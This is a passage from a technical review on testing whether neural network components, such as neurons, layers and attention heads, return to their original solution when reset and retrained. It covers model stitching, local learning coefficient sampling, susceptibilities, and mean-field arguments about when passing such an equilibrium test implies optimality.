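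One experiment replaced the sender with random numbers, using thousands of noisy copies of a single random vector for each class. When these vectors were stitched into an ImageNet classifier before its third block, it classified them with 96.6% accuracy, and from the fourth block onwards with 100%. The same classifier scored 76.1% on its own photographs. In another test, the lower part of an ImageNet network was stitched to the final layer of a birdsong classifier, and the combination reached 88.4% on ten classes of photographs. The birdsong classifier scored 78.0% on its own ten kinds of birdsong.

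Smith and colleagues think these stitches worked mainly because the sender's activations formed well-separated clusters, one per class. The stitch then only has to move each cluster to where the receiver gives the right label. Accuracy fell when they added enough noise to make the random clusters overlap, which supports this explanation.

Stitching sometimes fails. Random clusters gave less than 5% accuracy when fed into the ImageNet network before its first or second block. Stitching from a network trained on images with altered textures into an ordinary ImageNet network also failed. Such failures are ambiguous because a suitable linear map may not exist, or training may have failed to find it.

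Two of their experiments used both halves of a single network, so they are the most relevant to self-consistency. In one, they reconnected the halves of a digit-recognition network with a new layer, called a stitch, and trained the stitch to give every image the next label up, so that a 7 counted as an 8. The network learned the shifted labels about as accurately as it had learned the original ones, especially when the stitch was in the later layers. So freezing the upper layers does not force a new layer to restore the original computation.

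In the other case, the network that had learned digits on random colours became more accurate when stitched to itself. The stitch had added something new instead of restoring the normal flow of activations. It probably learned to use the colours, which predicted the digit in the data used to train it.

### What recovered loss leaves open

Like a stitch, recovered loss in a self-consistency test shows only that the frozen layers above can use the activations they get to produce the right answers. A full layer has even more freedom than a stitch. A typical three-by-three convolution has nine times as many weights as the one-by-one convolution that Smith and colleagues used, given the same numbers of input and output channels.

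An advantage of a self-consistency test is that the original layers below the retrained layer stay frozen, so it can only use information that they pass on. But if they pass on both colour and shape, and both predict the label, the layer may have used shape before retraining and colour afterwards. The two versions could have identical loss on the training data, so the researcher would have to test both on images where colour and shape predict different labels.

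Changing the loss function does not solve the problem. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) repeated the comparison with stitches trained to predict the correct labels, the receiver's outputs, or the receiver's activations. One sender had learned to classify images from a single added pixel whose colour indicated the class, while the receiver had learned from ordinary images. Every version of standard stitching still rated the two as highly similar in the deeper layers.

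Their remedy is to train the stitch on synthetic inputs. For each training image, they adjust random noise until the sender's activations at the joint nearly match those for the real image. They train the stitch with the receiver's own response to each synthetic input as the target, then test it on real images. If the receiver depends on information that the sender discards, it responds differently to the real and synthetic versions, and the stitch learns a poor conversion. With this method, the similarity between the pixel-based sender and the ordinary receiver fell to chance in the deeper layers.

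The method from Athanasiadis and colleagues works only if the training target depends on the receiver's response, so it does not help a stitch trained only on the correct labels. They also note that no definitive measure of functional similarity exists to check the method against, and they tested it only on image classifiers.

A researcher could adapt the idea to a retrained layer by constructing pairs of inputs that produce nearly the same activations in the original layer, then checking whether they also do so in the retrained layer. They would then repeat the check starting with pairs that match in the retrained layer. A layer that had switched from responding to shape to responding to colour could pass a test based on loss but would probably fail this one. Because the frozen neighbouring layers fix the order of the units, the researcher can also correlate each new unit's activations with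 those of the old unit in the same position, as long as they ignore differences that have no effect on the next layer.

### Has anyone done this in a transformer?

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have reset one transformer layer or attention head to random weights, retrained it with the rest of the model frozen, and checked whether this recovered the original. Two experiments come fairly close.

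*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) reset induction heads during training. These heads help a model continue a repeated sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and attending to the token that followed it. Every head that showed this pattern strongly enough was reset, while the rest of the model kept learning rather than staying fixed. More induction heads formed than in ordinary training, and the paper concluded that the model tends to converge on similar solutions when the data stay the same. This is evidence that training favours induction heads in general, but not that the rest of a trained model would restore a particular one.

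The result also depended on the optimiser, which keeps running records of past gradients to set the size of its steps. When the researchers also erased these records for the reset heads, training got stuck, and every head in the model shifted towards the induction pattern. Researchers who retrain a head should therefore report how they handled these records.

A related experiment penalised the usual induction pattern directly. The model still learned to copy, but it read the information from positions one step away. A test scored by copying accuracy would not have detected this change in mechanism.

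The other experiment did freeze the background. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) deals with heads that have stopped doing useful work and attend to the marker at the start of the text. The procedure gives such a head new random weights for choosing where to attend and what to read. It sets the head's output weights to zero so that the head does not disturb later layers at first, then trains only the reset weights. Because the aim is repair, the researchers do not want the head to return to its original state.

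None of the collapsed heads recovered when trained for 15 passes through the data without being reset. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* describes the collapsed state as a sharp local minimum and says the random restart let heads escape it. If so, a head can settle into at least two states while the rest of the model stays frozen, and its starting weights help determine which. A self-consistency test on a head would need many random starts to show how often each state occurs. Sampling only near the trained weights, which the next section covers, could easily miss other states.

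## What does sampling a component's weights add to retraining it?

Retraining a component produces one set of weights per run. If those weights differ from the originals, the researcher still has to find out whether the difference matters. Sampling helps by showing how much the component's weights can vary with little loss in performance while the rest of the network stays fixed.

### From one solution to a distribution

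Under training with noise and weight decay, the single-neuron distribution introduced earlier extends to any component. With $v$ for the component's weights and $u^*$ for the frozen weights of the rest of the network, it is

$$p(v\mid u^*)\propto\exp\left(-\frac1T\left[L(u^*,v)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert v\rVert^2\right]\right).$$

An attention head can have tens of thousands of weights or more, and a sampler may never explore all the good settings in a reasonable time. Researchers therefore usually sample only near the trained weights $v^*$. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, use the distribution

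$$p(v)\propto\exp\left(-n\beta\,L(u^*,v)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert v-v^*\rVert^2\right).$$

The constant $n\beta$ corresponds to $1/T$. A restraint of strength $\gamma$ replaces weight decay and pulls the weights towards their trained values instead of towards zero.

### The local learning coefficient

Wang and colleagues use these samples to calculate a measure of complexity called the weight-refined local learning coefficient. The measure comes from singular learning theory, which describes Bayesian learning in models where many different weight settings compute the same function.

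*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) illustrates the coefficient with two weights that affect the output only through their sum, so that the loss rises by $(v_1+v_2)^2$. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. The settings that raise the loss by less than $\epsilon$ form a strip whose width is proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$, and the exponent $\tfrac12$ is the coefficient. In general, a direction adds $\tfrac12$ if the loss rises quadratically along it, $\tfrac14$ if the loss rises as the fourth power, and nothing if the loss doesn't change.

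Freezing the background also affects the result in this example. The weights $v_1$ and $v_2$ each have a coefficient of $\tfrac12$ when the other is frozen. These separate values add up to 1, twice the value for the pair, because a frozen weight can't compensate for changes in the other. Ji and colleagues measured a much smaller effect in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. Sampling its eight first-layer heads together gave 3.90, while the separate estimates added up to 4.14.

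Nobody can calculate the exponent directly for a real attention head, so Wang and colleagues estimate it from samples:

1. Start at the trained weights and freeze everything outside the component.
2. Take noisy gradient steps that change only the component:

$$v_{\text{next}}=v-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\Big[n\beta\,\nabla_v L(u^*,v)+\gamma\,(v-v^*)\Big]+\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the step size and $\xi$ is fresh random noise.

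3. Record the loss along the way and average it over the samples.
4. Subtract the loss at the trained weights and multiply by $n\beta$:

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[L(u^*,v)\big]-L(u^*,v^*)\Big).$$

Multiplying by $n\beta$ compensates for the fact that a larger $n\beta$ keeps the samples at a lower loss. In a direction where the loss has a strong quadratic rise, its average increase is close to $1/(2n\beta)$, so multiplying by $n\beta$ gives about $\tfrac12$ however steep the direction is.

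Wang and colleagues used $n\beta=30$, $\gamma=200$ and a step size of 0.001, with four sampling runs of 200 draws each. Suppose a component has four independent weights, and moving a weight by $\delta$ raises the loss by $\tfrac12\mu\delta^2$, where $\mu$ is the curvature. With the same $n\beta$ and $\gamma$, perfect sampling would give the following.

| Curvature $\mu$ | Typical distance from the trained weight | Contribution to $\hat\lambda$ |
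|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.018 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.070 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.071 | 0 |

The estimate is 0.78, which corresponds to an average rise in loss of 0.026. The true coefficient is 1.5, because the loss constrains three of the four weights. The sampler barely detects the third of these, because the restraint keeps that weight so close to its trained value that it has little effect on the loss.

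### Sixteen attention heads

Wang and colleagues applied the method to a small language model with about 3 million weights. It has two layers of eight attention heads and no other processing layers. They classified the heads by their behaviour at the end of training:

- Two heads in the first layer attend to the previous token (a word or piece of a word), and one attends to the current token.
- Two heads in the second layer are induction heads, which continue repeated sequences.
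- The other eleven are "multigram" heads. They help predict common token sequences, including ones with gaps, such as an opening bracket and its closing partner.

They then estimated each head's coefficient at many points during training. The heads' curves started out similar and later separated, and heads of the same type had curves of similar shape. Standard clustering algorithms, given only the curves, largely recovered the types. In the second layer, heads with higher final coefficients had memorised more multigrams, while the induction heads, whose behaviour a simple rule can describe, had low coefficients.

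With ordinary training text as the sampling data, the two induction heads ended with nearly identical coefficients, but with computer code, one head's coefficient was clearly higher. Wang and colleagues checked this by ablating each head and looking at the tokens whose predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher coefficient, more of these tokens involved punctuation and special characters.

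The researchers also trained three more networks from different random starts. Groupings fitted to the first network mostly carried over to the others, apart from a few misplaced heads. Two of the four networks had two induction heads and the other two had one. Retraining the whole network reproduced the kinds of component but not their exact arrangement, as with the frequencies in modular addition.

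These results suggest that if an induction head has a low coefficient, two retrained copies could have quite different weights and still do the same thing, because the background leaves many directions free. In a self-consistency test on such a head, it makes more sense to compare attention patterns and outputs than weights.

### Step size and restraint

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the true coefficients of their heads are unknown, and they trust the ordering of the heads more than the values. The four-weight example shows why the values are so uncertain. Weakening the restraint from 200 to 2 raises the estimate from 0.78 to 1.30, and strengthening it to 20,000 lowers the estimate to 0.07.

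The step size matters too, because the noisy steps only approximate the intended distribution. At a step size of 0.001, the weight with curvature 100 overshoots on every step and contributes five times too much, raising the total to about 2.7. Above a curvature of about 127, the steps would diverge. Reducing the step size to 0.0001 brings the total down to 0.82, close to the correct 0.78, but the starting position in a free direction then takes about a hundred steps to lose most of its influence. The sampler would therefore have little time to explore in only 200 draws.

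Ji and colleagues found a more serious problem in Pythia-1B. They ran the sampler on five components and on the whole model at four points in training, with the standard settings of a widely used software library. Depending on the step size, the samples ended at a typical distance of about three or seven times the usual size of a weight. No run ended in the region where the model's predictions stayed nearly the same. The estimates were negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases, which is impossible for a true coefficient. The gradient steps had fine-tuned the model on the small batch of test data, so its loss fell below the starting value.

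A stronger restraint did not solve the problem. Keeping the samples close enough required a $\gamma$ of about 700,000, and at that strength the loss had almost no influence on where they went. The average rise in loss then measures only the total curvature, not the number of constrained directions.

Ji and colleagues instead specified how far the weights could move relative to their usual size, and used a sampler that accepts or rejects each proposed change according to its effect on the loss. They compared the resulting estimates with the effect of ablating each of the model's 144 heads and feed-forward blocks. The rank correlation was 0.64 on a synthetic bracket-matching task but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. When they allowed every weight the same absolute movement, which also changed the scale of the perturbations, the correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.56. The ranking of components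 therefore depends on how the researcher measures distance between weights.

The researchers also calculated the estimate at larger values of $n\beta/\gamma$, assuming an exactly quadratic loss. It grew about fourfold for each tenfold increase in $n\beta/\gamma$ and did not level off at a value that could be taken as the true number of constrained directions. Ji and colleagues did not test the 3-million-weight model, where ablation and the additional training runs support the grouping of heads. But their results are a good reason to report how far the samples moved and how much the predictions changed, along with the estimate.

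### How the samples respond to new data

In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) use similar samples to study how a component would respond to slightly different training data. They borrow the idea of susceptibility from physics, where it describes how strongly a material's magnetisation responds to a weak magnetic field.

Suppose a researcher replaces a small share $h$ of the data with text of another kind. Let $\phi$ be the rise in the original loss when only the component's weights move, and let $\Delta L$ be the loss on the new text minus the loss on the original data. The susceptibility is

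$$\chi=\frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\,\mathbb{E}_h[\phi]\;\Big|_{h=0}=-\operatorname{Cov}(\phi,\Delta L).$$

The covariance on the right uses only samples drawn with the original data, so nobody has to retrain the network or sample it again. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that the new data multiply each sample's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{-n\beta h\,\Delta L}$, so samples that do badly on the new text become less likely.

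A head might have two equally likely settings. One raises the original loss by 0.1 and the loss on computer code by 0.2, while the other raises them by 0.3 and 0.8. The covariance between $\phi$ and $\Delta L$ is 0.02, so $\chi=-0.02$. If code replaces 1% of the data and $n\beta=30$, the setting with the higher loss on code becomes less likely, and the average of $\phi$ falls from 0.2 to 0.194.

Baker and colleagues calculate a susceptibility for each head and each token in its context. They standardise the scores, then interpret a negative score as a sign that the head helps predict the token and a positive score as a sign that the head suppresses it.

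They tested the method on the same 3-million-weight model and looked for the main patterns in the scores. The strongest pattern was almost uniform across heads and accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. They relate it to how the model divides text into words. The next pattern accounted for less than 2% in either layer, but it separated the induction heads and the first-layer heads that support them from all the others. This separation appeared in all four networks they trained.

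The strongest pattern may partly reflect how Baker and colleagues calculate the scores. Their estimator averages $\Delta L$ over samples in which all the network's weights move, so the rest of the network is not fully frozen. That average adds the same pattern of tokens to every head's scores, apart from a scale factor, and could make the heads look more alike than they are. The separation of the induction heads is harder to explain this way.

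Later work uses susceptibilities to map larger sets of patterns. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes each token in the small model by 16 numbers, one per head, and plots how tokens group together. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) found 510 interpretable clusters of tokens in Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million weights. About half of them matched features found by sparse autoencoders, a separate method that breaks a network's activations into simpler parts. *Patterning* (2026) works in the opposite direction, starting with a chosen change in the network and looking for changes to the data that would produce it.

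A susceptibility predicts how samples near the trained weights would shift, which may differ from what happens in training. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) checked one such prediction by retraining. Their transformer learned to generate 16-by-16 grids in which occupied cells form a connected path from bottom to top. Susceptibilities suggested that the network would learn about these paths more easily from grids with fewer occupied cells. When they retrained it, it learned to produce the paths faster on data weighted towards such grids and more slowly on data weighted towards fuller ones. This confirmed the direction of the effect for a whole network, but they did not retrain a single component with the rest frozen.

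### Why local sampling cannot replace retraining

Local sampling cannot show whether a component would return after a reset, because it starts at the trained weights and the restraint keeps it near them. Take a neuron whose contribution stays the same when all its weights change sign. If its weight vector has length 1, the flipped vector is 2 away. With $\gamma=200$, the restraint makes the flipped version less likely by a factor of $e^{400}$, even though it is equally good, so running the sampler for longer would not help. Retraining from symmetric random starts would produce each version about half the time.

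Because of the same limitation, the sampler would miss solutions that work differently. If held near one of the collapsed attention heads from the previous section, it could give a stable estimate of the head's complexity without reaching the head's working state.

The sampled distribution also leaves out weight decay, so nothing pulls weights that have no effect on the output towards zero, as retraining would.

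A trained solution can also be temporary. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to infer a linear rule from a few examples. When the training data contained an intermediate number of distinct rules, the networks first approached a general method and then moved towards one specialised to those rules. The researchers attribute this to a changing trade-off between loss and complexity, and support their explanation with local learning coefficients for the whole model.

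In the Bayesian theory behind their explanation, the preferred solution has the lowest value of roughly $nL+\lambda\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of examples, $L$ is the solution's loss and $\lambda$ is its coefficient. Suppose a simpler solution has a coefficient of 10, and a more complex one has a coefficient of 30 but a loss that is lower by 0.01. The simpler solution is preferred up to about 20,000 examples, and the more complex one after that. Local sampling can estimate each solution's coefficient, but only once the researcher has found both solutions. Gradient descent also may not reach the preferred one.

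*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) draws a similar distinction between susceptibilities and experiments in which training continues. A researcher can compare the variation among continued runs with the differences between starting points, but can't make this comparison using averages over samples near a single set of weights.

For a small enough component, a researcher could combine sampling and retraining by removing the restraint and restoring the original weight decay and noise. Some sampling runs would start from the trained weights and others from random ones. If both groups settled into the same distribution, the runs from random weights would have recovered the component, and the samples would show how much it can vary. If the groups stayed apart, the component might have several stable states, or the runs might have been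 too short. For larger components, retraining from several random starts and sampling locally around each result would take less compute.

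## What does passing an equilibrium test prove?

If a component returns to its original weights after being reset and retrained, those weights were probably already a best response to the rest of the network. If every component passes, the network is probably close to an equilibrium, where no component can improve the training objective by changing alone. A better network may still exist, because changing several components together might improve the objective. Wide two-layer networks are an exception, since a thorough enough test on their neurons would prove that no better network is possible.

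### From zero gradient to global minimum

A researcher might want to draw any of these conclusions about a trained network, from weakest to strongest.

| Conclusion | What cannot lower the training objective |
|---|---|
| Zero gradient | Tiny changes to the weights, to a first approximation |
| Best response of each component | Any change to one component, however large |
| Local minimum of the whole network | Any small change, including changes to several components together |
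| Global minimum | Any change at all |

A global minimum meets every condition in the table, but a local minimum may not meet the best-response condition, because a component may have a better setting far from its current one.

Retraining a neuron can reveal more than checking its gradient. Suppose a neuron with one weight $w$ outputs $w^2$, and the target is 1. The gradient of the squared error $(1-w^2)^2$ is zero at $w=0$, so gradient descent starting exactly there would never change the weight. But if we retrained the neuron from a random start, its weight would go to $1$ or $-1$.

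Even if the retrained part returns to its original solution, this is still weaker evidence than a proof that the solution is a best response, because training may reach the same poor solution twice. Linear networks avoid this problem when a single neuron is retrained. Balduzzi (2016) points out in *Deep Online Convex Optimization with Gated Games* that their loss is a convex function of each single neuron's weights, so every local minimum for that neuron is also a global one. The loss is not convex in all the weights together, and any nonlinear activation function removes the guarantee even for single neurons.

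### Components as players in a game

Game theorists call a state a Nash equilibrium if no player can do better by changing only their own choice. Two friends may both prefer a new messaging app to their old one, but neither gains by switching alone, so staying with the old app is a Nash equilibrium. *Competition, stability, and functionality in excitatory-inhibitory neural circuits* (2025) treats neurons as players that each adjust their activity to minimise their own energy, and notes that the resulting equilibrium may not be the best state overall. In a self-consistency test, the players are components that adjust their weights to improve one shared training objective. Even with a shared objective, they can be stuck like the two friends, in a state they could improve only if several of them changed together.

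Real components may have several local minima, so a true best response is often too demanding a requirement. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto define a weaker condition, the local Nash equilibrium, in which each player's current choice is the best within some neighbourhood of it.

Schuurmans and Zinkevich (2016) turned neural network training into a game in *Deep Learning Games*. Each neuron has a player that chooses the neuron's incoming weights and scores better when the loss is lower. Other players replace the loss and the activation functions with straight lines that touch the curves from below. These lines have the correct slopes at the current weights but no curvature, so a neuron's player can improve its score exactly when the gradient for its weights is not zero.

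Schuurmans and Zinkevich proved that, for networks with smooth, convex activation functions and no limits on the weights, the Nash equilibria of this game correspond exactly to the points where the gradient of the loss is zero. In the example above, $w=0$ is therefore an equilibrium, although retraining the neuron on the real loss would find a better weight. Their theorem thus supports only the weakest conclusion in the table. Their guarantee of a global minimum covers only models with a single layer of weights and a convex loss, where one player controls all the weights and no coordination is needed.

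### Two weights that can only improve together

A network with one linear neuron is enough to show how a pass can mislead. Let $u$ be its input weight and $v$ its output weight, and train it to reproduce its input with a weight decay of 0.1. If the average squared input is 1, the objective is

$$L(u,v)=\tfrac12(1-uv)^2+0.05\,(u^2+v^2).$$

Suppose both weights are zero, so the objective is 0.5. With $v$ frozen at zero, the output is zero whatever $u$ is, and the objective reduces to $0.5+0.05u^2$. Retraining $u$ from any starting value brings it back to zero. The same is true of $v$ when $u$ is frozen at zero, so both weights pass, and each is the only best response to the other.

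If both weights move together to $t$, the objective becomes $\tfrac12(1-t^2)^2+0.1t^2$. This falls as soon as $t$ moves away from zero, and it reaches 0.095 at $t^2=0.9$. So zero is a saddle point, where the objective rises in some directions and falls in others. Retraining one weight at a time moves only along that weight's own axis, where the curvature at zero is $0.1$, and so misses the line $u=v$, where the curvature is $-0.9$.

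With a weight decay of 2 instead of 0.1, zero would be the global minimum, and both weights would again return to it, so the test would give the same result.

A researcher can expose the saddle by enlarging the component to include both weights and retraining them together, which leads to the better solution from almost any random start. Disturbing the background slightly also exposes it. With $v$ frozen at 0.01, retraining moves $u$ to about 0.1, and retraining $v$ with $u$ frozen there moves $v$ to 0.91.

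Ordinary training would end at this saddle only if it started with $u$ exactly equal to $-v$. But training can spend a long time near a saddle, so a network saved during a plateau in the loss might appear to be at equilibrium.

### Neurons that have stopped changing

*To update or not to update?* (Bragagnolo, Tartaglione and Grangetto, 2022) uses "equilibrium" in a different sense. Its method saves computation during training by skipping updates to neurons that have settled. After each pass through the data, the method compares a neuron's outputs on a small set of inputs with its outputs one pass earlier, using cosine similarity, which ignores overall size. If this similarity has almost stopped changing, the method skips the neuron's updates in the next pass. The neuron can start learning again later, for instance after a change in step size.

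In a 32-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the method's standard threshold cut the computation for weight updates by almost 40% compared with a threshold of zero, while accuracy stayed at about 93%. The method is useful for saving computation, but it never resets a neuron or looks for a better setting. Both weights in the example above would count as settled at zero. Even a neuron whose outputs keep changing can count as settled if they change by the same amount each time.

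### When no new neuron can help

In a wide two-layer network, passing the test can support a much stronger conclusion if the component is a whole neuron. The network's output is an average over its neurons, so it depends linearly on their distribution. With a convex loss, such as squared error, the training objective is therefore convex in that distribution, even though it is not convex in the weights.

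The difference is in how one combines two solutions. In the linear example, a population of neurons with $a=w=1$ produces the output $x$, as does one with $a=w=-1$. Averaging the two populations' weights gives neurons with zero weights and no output, but a network with half its neurons from each population still produces $x$.

Write $g_\theta(x)$ for the contribution of a neuron with weights $\theta$, $r(x)$ for the residual and $k$ for the weight decay. Without noise, the neuron's energy is

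$$V(\theta)=-\big\langle r(x)\,g_\theta(x)\big\rangle+\frac k2\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

Replacing a small share $\varepsilon$ of the neurons with neurons that have weights $\theta$ changes the objective by about $\varepsilon$ times the difference between $V(\theta)$, the energy of a neuron with those weights, and the average energy of the existing neurons. *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, 2018) shows that a distribution of neurons is globally optimal if every neuron in it has the lowest energy that any neuron could have.

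The proof starts by gradually mixing any other distribution into the current one. The objective cannot fall at first, because no incoming neuron has lower energy than the neurons it replaces. The objective is also convex along this path, so its slope never decreases and the objective cannot fall later either. The other distribution is therefore no better.

A wide version of the linear network with all its weights at zero fails this condition. The residual is the full target $x$, so a neuron with $a=w=1$ has an energy of $-1+0.1=-0.9$. Replacing 1% of the neurons with such neurons lowers the objective from 0.5 to about 0.491. Once the output has grown to $0.9x$, every neuron in the trained network has zero energy, which was shown earlier to be the lowest possible. The objective is then 0.095, so no network of this kind can go lower, however many neurons it has.

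*On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* (Chizat and Bach, 2018) proves that a distribution of neurons is optimal if and only if no possible neuron has negative energy and every neuron already present has zero energy. The threshold is zero because the total amount of neurons can vary.

### The assumptions behind the result

The condition applies to networks with one hidden layer whose neurons contribute separately to the output. The loss must be convex, and any penalty on the weights must be a sum of one term per neuron. Mei and colleagues state the condition for squared error and assume that the energies vary continuously and have a lower bound. Their version concerns an infinitely wide network, but under mild conditions the lowest error a network with $N$ neurons can reach is within a constant divided by $N$ of the infinite network's lowest error.

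Recognising an optimal network is easier than guaranteeing that training will produce one. A distribution of neurons stops changing under gradient descent whenever the energy has zero gradient at every neuron in it, even if a neuron outside it would have much lower energy. Gradient descent moves neurons continuously, so they cannot jump across a barrier to a region of lower energy.

Chizat and Bach prove that training without noise reaches the global minimum under further conditions. Multiplying some or all of a neuron's weights by a constant must scale its contribution and its penalty in the same way. The neurons' initial weights must also be spread widely enough. With S-shaped activations, for instance, the output weights can start at zero if the input weights cover every possible value. The proof also assumes that training converges and that some technical smoothness conditions hold. It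 applies as the number of neurons goes to infinity, and for ReLU networks the weights must be written in a modified form.

In one experiment, ReLU networks were trained to match a target generated by four neurons. Training failed with five neurons but succeeded with 10 and 100, so the network did not have to be very large in this simple case.

Mei and colleagues also constructed an example where training reached a low error from one scale of starting weights but a high error from another. The networks had 800 neurons with an activation that dips before it rises, and had to tell apart two groups of points with the same centre but different spreads. A test neuron started at the scale that led to the high error might get stuck as the original neurons did, letting the network pass the test despite its high error. Trying several starting scales would make this kind of false pass less likely.

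### When noise makes the solution unique

Without noise, more than one distribution can be optimal. With squared error, all optimal distributions produce the same output on the training data, but their neurons can differ. In the linear example, any distribution with $a=w$ and an average $aw$ of 0.9 is optimal.

Mei and colleagues prove that with both noise and weight decay, only one distribution of neurons satisfies the self-consistency equations, provided each neuron's contribution is bounded and sufficiently smooth. The solution is unique because the noisy objective includes a reward for spreading the neurons out, which makes it strictly convex. This distribution is the global minimum of the noisy objective, and training converges to it from any reasonable starting distribution. Under these conditions, a perfect match between the original neurons and fully trained test neurons would prove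 that the network is optimal for the noisy objective.

Magnets can have several self-consistent states because aligned spins reinforce one another. Neurons that fit the target instead slow the growth of similar neurons, because they shrink the residual that drives that growth.

The solution is unique for the population but not for each neuron. In the mixed phase from *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, for example, a retrained neuron may end up in a different cluster from the original, even though a large population would fill the clusters in the right proportions.

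A near match also has a precise meaning. Let $\rho$ be the distribution of the network's neurons, $\hat\rho$ the one that test neurons would reach against it, and $\rho_*$ the optimal one. *Convex Analysis of the Mean Field Langevin Dynamics* (2022) relates $\hat\rho$ to the remaining distance from the optimum. Convexity gives

$$F(\rho)-F(\rho_*)\le T\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\hat\rho),$$

where $F$ is the noisy objective, $T$ is the temperature and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. With $T=0.01$ and a divergence of 0.5, the network would be within 0.005 of the optimum. The divergence is hard to estimate from samples when each neuron has many weights.

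The loss at the noisy optimum is slightly above the lowest possible loss, by an amount at most proportional to $T$ times the number of weights per neuron. Training time may also grow exponentially with the number of weights per neuron, but it does not depend on the number of neurons in the network.

### Why retraining runs are not a proof

The optimality condition covers every possible neuron, but a researcher can train only a finite number. In a wide network, finding one test neuron with lower energy than the existing neurons' average proves that the network is not optimal. No matter how many attempts fail to find such a neuron, the next one might succeed.

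Suppose one random start in a thousand leads to an improvement. With 2,048 test neurons, the chance that at least one finds it is about 87%. If an improvement requires 20 starting weights to have the right signs, only about one start in a million qualifies, and the chance drops to 0.2%. Chizat and Bach note that finding the best new neuron is NP-hard for activations such as ReLU, so no known efficient method works in every case.

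Small problems allow a more systematic search. For given input weights $w$, the best output weight has a simple formula, and inserting it into the energy gives

$$\frac k2\lVert w\rVert^2-\frac{1}{2k}\big\langle r(x)\,\phi(w\cdot x)\big\rangle^2.$$

In the clover experiment, a researcher could evaluate this expression on a fine grid of the two input weights without training any neurons. If the researcher also knew a limit on how fast the energy can change between grid points, the search could come close to a proof. But with 20 input weights, even a grid of ten values per weight would have $10^{20}$ points.

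Symmetry can also make the search manageable. For an easier version of the task with two groups of points, Mei and colleagues considered a solution in which the neurons' input weights all have the same length and are spread evenly over all directions. They then only had to compare the energy at different lengths, which they did numerically. When the two groups had spreads of $1+\Delta$ and $1-\Delta$ and there were many inputs, the solution was optimal for $\Delta$ up to about 0.47. Beyond that, neurons with input weights of another length would have lowered the error.

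### Why deep networks are different

With more than one hidden layer, a first-layer neuron affects the output only through later neurons, whose weights also change during training. The output is therefore no longer an average of separate contributions from the neurons in each layer. Mixing two sets of first-layer neurons does not simply mix the outputs of two networks, so the convexity argument no longer applies.

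Adding a third weight to the linear example makes the problem worse:

$$L(u,v,w)=\tfrac12(1-uvw)^2+0.05\,(u^2+v^2+w^2).$$

With all three weights at zero, the objective is again 0.5, but this time zero is a local minimum. Retraining any two weights together brings them back to zero, because the third weight is fixed at zero and blocks the signal. With all three at about 0.96, the objective is 0.145.

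In a linear network with two hidden layers and all weights at zero, every single-neuron test would pass, no matter how wide the layers are. A new first-layer neuron has no effect because the second layer's output weights are all zero, and a new second-layer neuron receives no signal from the first layer. In a network with one hidden layer, by contrast, a new neuron has its own input and output weights and can start to fit the target immediately.

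Chizat and Bach left networks with more layers for future work. For such networks, passing a test on each component is at most evidence of equilibrium.

### False passes and false failures

A false pass occurs when the component returns but the network lacks the property the researcher wants to establish. A false failure occurs when the network has the property but the component does not return. The table lists the main causes and a check for each.

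| Result | Cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| False pass | Components could improve only together | Retrain larger groups; disturb the background slightly |
| False pass | The new component gets stuck in the same poor solution as the old one | Use several starting distributions |
| False pass | The network hardly needs the component | Measure the loss before retraining |
| False pass | The component restores the loss in a new way, as successful stitches can | Compare activations on specially chosen inputs |
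| False pass | The comparison overlooks a few specialised neurons | Weight neurons by their contribution to the output |
| False failure | Several solutions are equally good | Compare functions, or distributions over many runs |
| False failure | Training cannot find its way back | Restart near the original weights |
| False failure | Without noise, the residual is too small to make test neurons grow | Restore the original noise, or replay the residuals from training |
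| False failure | The weight decay, data or output scale has changed | Match the original objective |
| False failure | A test neuron gets too little of the signal that a specialised neuron had | Remove the specialised neuron first |

After a failure in training without noise, the researcher should compare the objective, including the weight penalty, before and after retraining. If the new component achieves a lower value, the original was not a best response and the failure is real. If the values are equal, retraining has found an alternative solution. If the new value is higher, retraining got stuck or stopped too early.

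### Equilibrium does not identify a computation

A component's best response is defined by the objective, not by what the component computes, so a network that has learned nothing can be in equilibrium. Göring and colleagues found that with too little data or too much noise, the neurons in the only stable solution of their equations keep the distribution that weight decay alone would give them. Test neurons trained against such a network would follow the same distribution, so the network should pass the test.

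With weight decay, a pass shows at least that a component is useful. Suppose setting all its weights to zero removes its contribution. If its best response is not zero, zeroing the weights must raise the loss by at least as much as it lowers the penalty. In the two-weight example, setting $u$ to zero at the better solution raises the loss from 0.005 to 0.5 and lowers the penalty by only 0.045. This would be true whatever the neuron detected, even an accidental pattern in the training data.

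Passing an equilibrium test does not show which mechanism a network uses, so the mechanism needs separate evidence. In modular addition, for example, Dmitry and Lauren point out that both ordinary networks and mean-field models can either add angles (the "clock" mechanism) or average points on the circle (the "pizza" mechanism), given suitable modifications.

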